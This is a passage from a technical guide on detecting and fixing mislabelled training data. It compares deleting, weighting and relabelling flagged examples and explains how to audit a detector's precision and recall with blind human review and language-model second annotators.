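| Human review | Usually corrects the error | Usually keeps the label, at the cost of a reviewer's time |

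### Deletion, weighting and relabelling

Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 labels, and 300 of the flagged labels are wrong. Deleting all 500 examples removes 300 errors and about 2% of the clean data.

Relabelling them is riskier. Let P be the precision of the flags and a the share of mislabelled examples for which the proposed new label is right. Relabelling everything reduces the number of errors only if

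P × a > 1 − P

With two classes, a is 1, so precision must exceed 50%. With more classes, the new label for a mislabelled item can also be wrong. In the 2026 audit by Li and colleagues, the proposed label was the true class for 39% to 93% of the mislabelled images, depending on the dataset and model, with a median of 73%. At that median, precision must exceed 58%. Precision in the example is 60%, so relabelling would correct 219 errors and create 200.

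Real flags can be far less precise than that. In *Wake Vision* (2024), an image dataset for very small devices, confident learning flagged 632 validation labels, but a manual check found that only 81 were errors. Accepting every flag would have made 551 correct labels wrong. Its creators concluded that they could not clean the labels without people, which made the method too expensive for their much larger training set.

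Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Is More Effective in Label Noise Cleaning, Correction or Filtering?*, compare relabelling and deletion mathematically. They conclude that relabelling is better if both would leave a similar share of wrong labels. For individual examples, they recommend relabelling when the probability of an error is high and deleting when it is moderate. In the earlier beta-mixture example, that would mean relabelling at a loss of 0.5, where the noise posterior is 0.94, and deleting at 0.3, where it is 0.38. Badly chosen settings may also do less harm with deletion than with relabelling.

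*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that fits this advice. The researchers used language models to flag labels in two-class text data, then either flipped those labels or deleted the examples before training a classifier. Flipping worked better than deleting when the language models were very confident. When the researchers chose examples at random, deleting did less damage than flipping.

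How much it hurts to delete good examples varies between datasets. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* compared a strict filter, which removed an example only if every classifier disagreed with its label, with a filter that needed just a majority. The majority filter threw out more good data but gave better classifiers on average. The Google Play study, *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, found the opposite. Deleting the apps that all three detectors had flagged lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.0003, but deleting every app that any of them had flagged lowered it by 0.0228. (The maximum loss of 0.0055 mentioned earlier seems to apply only to flipping labels.)

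*Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a review, prefers weighting or relabelling to deletion, which can remove hard but valuable cases. With weights like those in the "soft" version of Garg and colleagues' method, a hard but correctly labelled case still contributes to training. However, weighting leaves the dataset unchanged, so the next person to use it gets the same wrong labels.

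### PLS: checking automatic corrections

Automatic relabelling during training is prone to self-confirmation. To limit it, *Is your noise correction noisy?* presents PLS (Pseudo-Loss Selection), which gives unreliable corrections less weight. PLS first uses a mixture model on the losses to find pictures with suspicious labels. For those pictures, it then does the following:

1. Make two slightly altered copies of the picture and average the network's predictions for them.
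2. Square the averaged probabilities and divide them by the largest, so that the top class gets a value of 1. This is the guessed label.
3. Compute the "pseudo-loss", the cross-entropy between the guessed label and the network's prediction for the unaltered picture.
4. Fit a second mixture of two Gaussians, this time to the pseudo-losses. The probability that a picture belongs to the low component becomes the weight of its correction.

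Suppose the network divides its probability between two classes and makes the same prediction for every copy. The pseudo-loss is then 0.13 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.92 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 1.39 for an even split. PLS therefore gives little weight to corrections the network is undecided about. If the network is confident and wrong, the pseudo-loss is low and the bad correction gets nearly full weight. Wrong corrections also became harder to recognise as training continued.

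The paper tested PLS on CIFAR-100 and on a set of web pictures. In one CIFAR-100 test, 20% of the pictures had wrong labels and another 40% were foreign pictures, taken from a different dataset, for which none of the 100 classes was right. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Version | 40% wrong labels | 20% wrong, 40% foreign | Web pictures, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.3 | 59.5 | 46.4 |
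| Corrections, all at full weight | 74.5 | 69.2 | 55.1 |
| Corrections, weighted by PLS | 75.6 | 69.5 | 55.7 |
| With contrastive training, full weight | 76.2 | 70.1 | 58.6 |
| With contrastive training, weighted by PLS | 77.4 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

Correcting the labels added 8 to 10 points, even though some corrections were wrong. Weighting the corrections added about one point at most, or up to 2.1 points when the network also used contrastive training, which gives pictures of the same class similar internal features. If a correction looks unreliable, PLS only trains the network to treat altered copies of that picture alike. This helps most with foreign pictures, because every correction for them is wrong.

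### The capsule-endoscopy study

*Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* combines relabelling, deletion and expert review. Its images come from a pill-sized camera that patients swallow, and a classifier has to separate normal frames from those with an abnormality such as a polyp. The cleaning works as follows:

1. Train a small image network three times and average each frame's losses.
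2. Fit a three-component mixture to the averages, with the highest component standing for wrong labels.
3. Estimate how far swapping each frame's label would lower its probability of being mislabelled, and swap the labels with the largest reductions.
4. Train three more networks, fit the mixture again and delete the frames that are now most likely to be mislabelled.

The researchers first tested this on Kvasir-Capsule, a dataset of 47,238 labelled frames, by flipping some labels themselves, mostly on frames that the network found difficult:

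| Labels flipped | Corrected or deleted | Clean frames deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 471 (1%) | 456 | 916 |
| 2,360 (5%) | 2,262 | 975 |
| 4,722 (10%) | 4,355 | 991 |

The method found at least 92% of the errors at each noise level. But with 1% noise, it deleted two clean frames for every error it dealt with.

They then cleaned Galar, a dataset of 3.5 million frames, swapping 31,650 labels and deleting 167,709 frames. The classifier's F1 score rose from 53.7% to 64.2% with the swaps alone and to 71.6% with both changes. The test set kept its original labels, so the cleaning can't have raised the score by making the test easier. The deletions may also have lost little information, because the camera can stay in one place for minutes and produce almost identical frames. They didn't compare these results with deleting the same number of frames at random.

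Three gastroenterologists reviewed 100 suspicious frames, and at least two of them judged the label wrong for 78. All three were co-authors, and two had helped create the dataset. The flags were more reliable for one class than for the other:

| Original label | Frames reviewed | Label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70 | 49 (70%) |
| Abnormal | 30 | 29 (97%) |

The 100 frames came from the 500 highest-ranked suspects, but the method changed or deleted about 199,000 frames. Precision is probably lower further down the list. The experts also didn't review any unflagged frames, so the study gives no estimate of how many errors remain in Galar.

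### Auditing the flags and the rest

Estimating both precision and recall requires two random samples, one of flagged labels and one of unflagged labels. Suppose nobody knows how many labels are wrong in the earlier dataset of 10,000 labels with 500 flags. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged labels and find that 120 are wrong. They also check 500 of the 9,500 unflagged labels and find that 10 are wrong.

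Of the 200 flagged labels sampled, 120 were wrong, so the estimated precision is 60%, and about 300 of all 500 flagged labels are wrong. The 95% margin of error for the precision is nearer 5 percentage points than the 7 given by the standard formula, 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), because the sample covers 40% of the flags.

In the unflagged sample, 2% of the labels are wrong, which implies about 190 missed errors among the 9,500. The estimated recall is

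300 / (300 + 190) = 61%

Flagged labels are over-represented among those reviewed, as they were in Zhu and colleagues' check of toxic comments. Calculating recall from the reviewed labels alone would therefore give a misleading 120/130, or 92%.

The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision, because it depends on only 10 errors:

| Errors found in the unflagged sample | Estimated missed errors | Estimated recall |
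|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 76% |
| 10 | 190 | 61% |
| 15 | 285 | 51% |

If a sample of 500 unflagged labels contains 10 errors, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1.0% to 3.7%, or roughly 90 to 350 missed errors among all the unflagged labels. If the flagged labels contain 300 errors, recall could be from about 46% to 77%. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take a sample of about 2,000 unflagged labels.

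Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same calculation for document searches in lawsuits. Small samples tend to make recall look too high. In one of his examples, the true recall was 25% but the estimates averaged 31%. If a sample contains no errors, recall looks perfect. When 2% of unflagged labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors, and a smaller sample has a higher chance, so someone who audits their own detector has an incentive to check fewer labels. Webber recommends a Bayesian interval, which allows for this skew.

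He also suggests dividing the unflagged labels into groups that are likely to have different error rates. Suppose 160 of the 190 missed errors are among the 1,000 labels just below the detector's threshold. Checking about 210 of those labels and 290 of the others would reduce the standard error of the estimate from about 60 missed errors to about 40, with no extra reviews.

#### Separate samples for each class and harm

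The overall figures can hide a detector that misses most of the dangerous errors. The 10,000 labels in the example could be made up like this:

| Observed label | Flagged | Wrong among flagged | Unflagged | Wrong among unflagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 400 | 270 | 600 | 10 | 96% |
| "Safe" | 100 | 30 | 8,900 | 180 | 14% |
| All | 500 | 300 | 9,500 | 190 | 61% |

The detector finds nearly all the safe items labelled "unsafe" but only one in seven of the unsafe items labelled "safe".

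A single random sample wouldn't measure this well. Among 500 unflagged labels, only about 32 would be "unsafe", and a harm category with 95 unflagged labels would contribute about five. Even if all five were correct, up to 45% of the category's unflagged labels could still be wrong. So the auditor needs to sample each class and harm category separately, from both the flagged and the unflagged labels, and can check every label in the smallest groups. Items labelled "safe" often have no harm category, so the auditor may have to group them by topic.

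### Blind re-annotation

These calculations assume that the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly reject 2% of correct labels, they will report about 10 errors in the unflagged sample even when the detector has missed nothing. Reviewers who know that an item was flagged may also look for a reason to change its label.

Blind re-annotation reduces this second problem. The auditor mixes flagged and unflagged items in random order and hides the original label, the detector's score and any suggested correction. Reviewers label each item using the written rules, and the auditor then compares their labels with the originals.

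Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much GPT-4's suggestions change the labels people choose. They asked 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, with five workers for each quote. The majority's labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested when workers couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could, depending on how the suggestions appeared. GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Seeing the suggestions didn't make the workers faster.

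The themes were subjective, so people may resist a suggestion more when a label is clearly wrong. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that suggestions influenced annotators on an objective task too. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, because they corrected more of its wrong labels. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, reports that hints from a model had almost no effect, with a kappa of 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. However, kappa could stay the same even if the hints changed which answers the annotators agreed on.

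If reviewers have already seen a suggestion, a statistical correction may help. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses one called CleverLabel. Suppose a share B of annotators would choose the suggested label unprompted, and a share δ of the rest accept it anyway. The observed acceptance rate is then A = B + (1 − B) × δ, which gives

B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

With A = 60% and δ = 20%, B is 50%. The correction depends on knowing δ, which may differ between reviewers.

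Blind reviewers can also miss things that a model would detect. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) therefore shows annotators the model's answer only after they have recorded their own, so their first judgement is independent and they can still correct an omission.

The review form should offer more choices than "right" or "wrong". In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), five workers checked each flagged example and could choose the original label, the suggested one, both or neither. If fewer than three supported the original label, the study counted it as an error and recorded whether a majority agreed on another answer. A dataset owner can replace the label if reviewers agree on a new one, but may need to allow two labels if both fit, or change the labelling rules if reviewers can't agree.

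### Language models as second annotators

A language model can review far more labels than people can. Nahum and colleagues tested this kind of review on four datasets in which labels say whether one text is factually consistent with another. They gave four models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, four different prompts each and averaged the answers. Two of the researchers then re-annotated the examples where the models' averaged answer differed from the original label. They worked through the examples in shuffled order and saw neither label.

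| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Disagreement alone was weak evidence of an error, but when the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The experts agreed on only 75.7% of cases before discussing them.

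Nahum and colleagues treated the original label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, so they couldn't find any errors that the models shared with the original annotators. Each correction changed a label to the answer the group of models had given, so the group's own score could only go up. This complicates the study's finding that language models perform up to 15% better on the corrected labels.

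Adding more models does less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the majority answers of 100 people on questions about pairs of sentences. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, n models are worth

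n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With n = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. (Some of these questions may have more than one defensible answer.) Combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene model or weighting them by accuracy recovered little of what independent votes would have added.

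Later studies found similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes on the same kind of task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a different family helped more than adding a prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that neither model family nor prompt style fully explained shared errors.

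The same problem can arise between a language model and a loss-based detector, especially if the detector is itself a fine-tuned language model. If both label any post that mentions a slur as harmful, for example, the language model confirms the detector's false flags on such posts. In the example with 300 true flags and 200 false ones, suppose the language model confirms 85% of the true flags. If it also rejects 85% of the false ones, it confirms 285 flags, of which 89% are real errors. If it shares many of the detector's mistakes and rejects only 40% of the false flags, it confirms 375, of which only 68% are real errors.

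Shared mistakes also inflate the recall estimate. If the language model accepted 6 of the 10 wrong labels in the unflagged sample, only 4 errors would be counted, and estimated recall would be about 80% instead of 61%.

For these reasons, a language model is more useful for choosing which labels people should check than for making the final decision. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses one this way on two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. Human reviewers had found errors in about 42% of the examples they checked in each dataset. The paper reports that having people check the most suspicious examples first greatly reduced the work of reviewing without lowering its quality.
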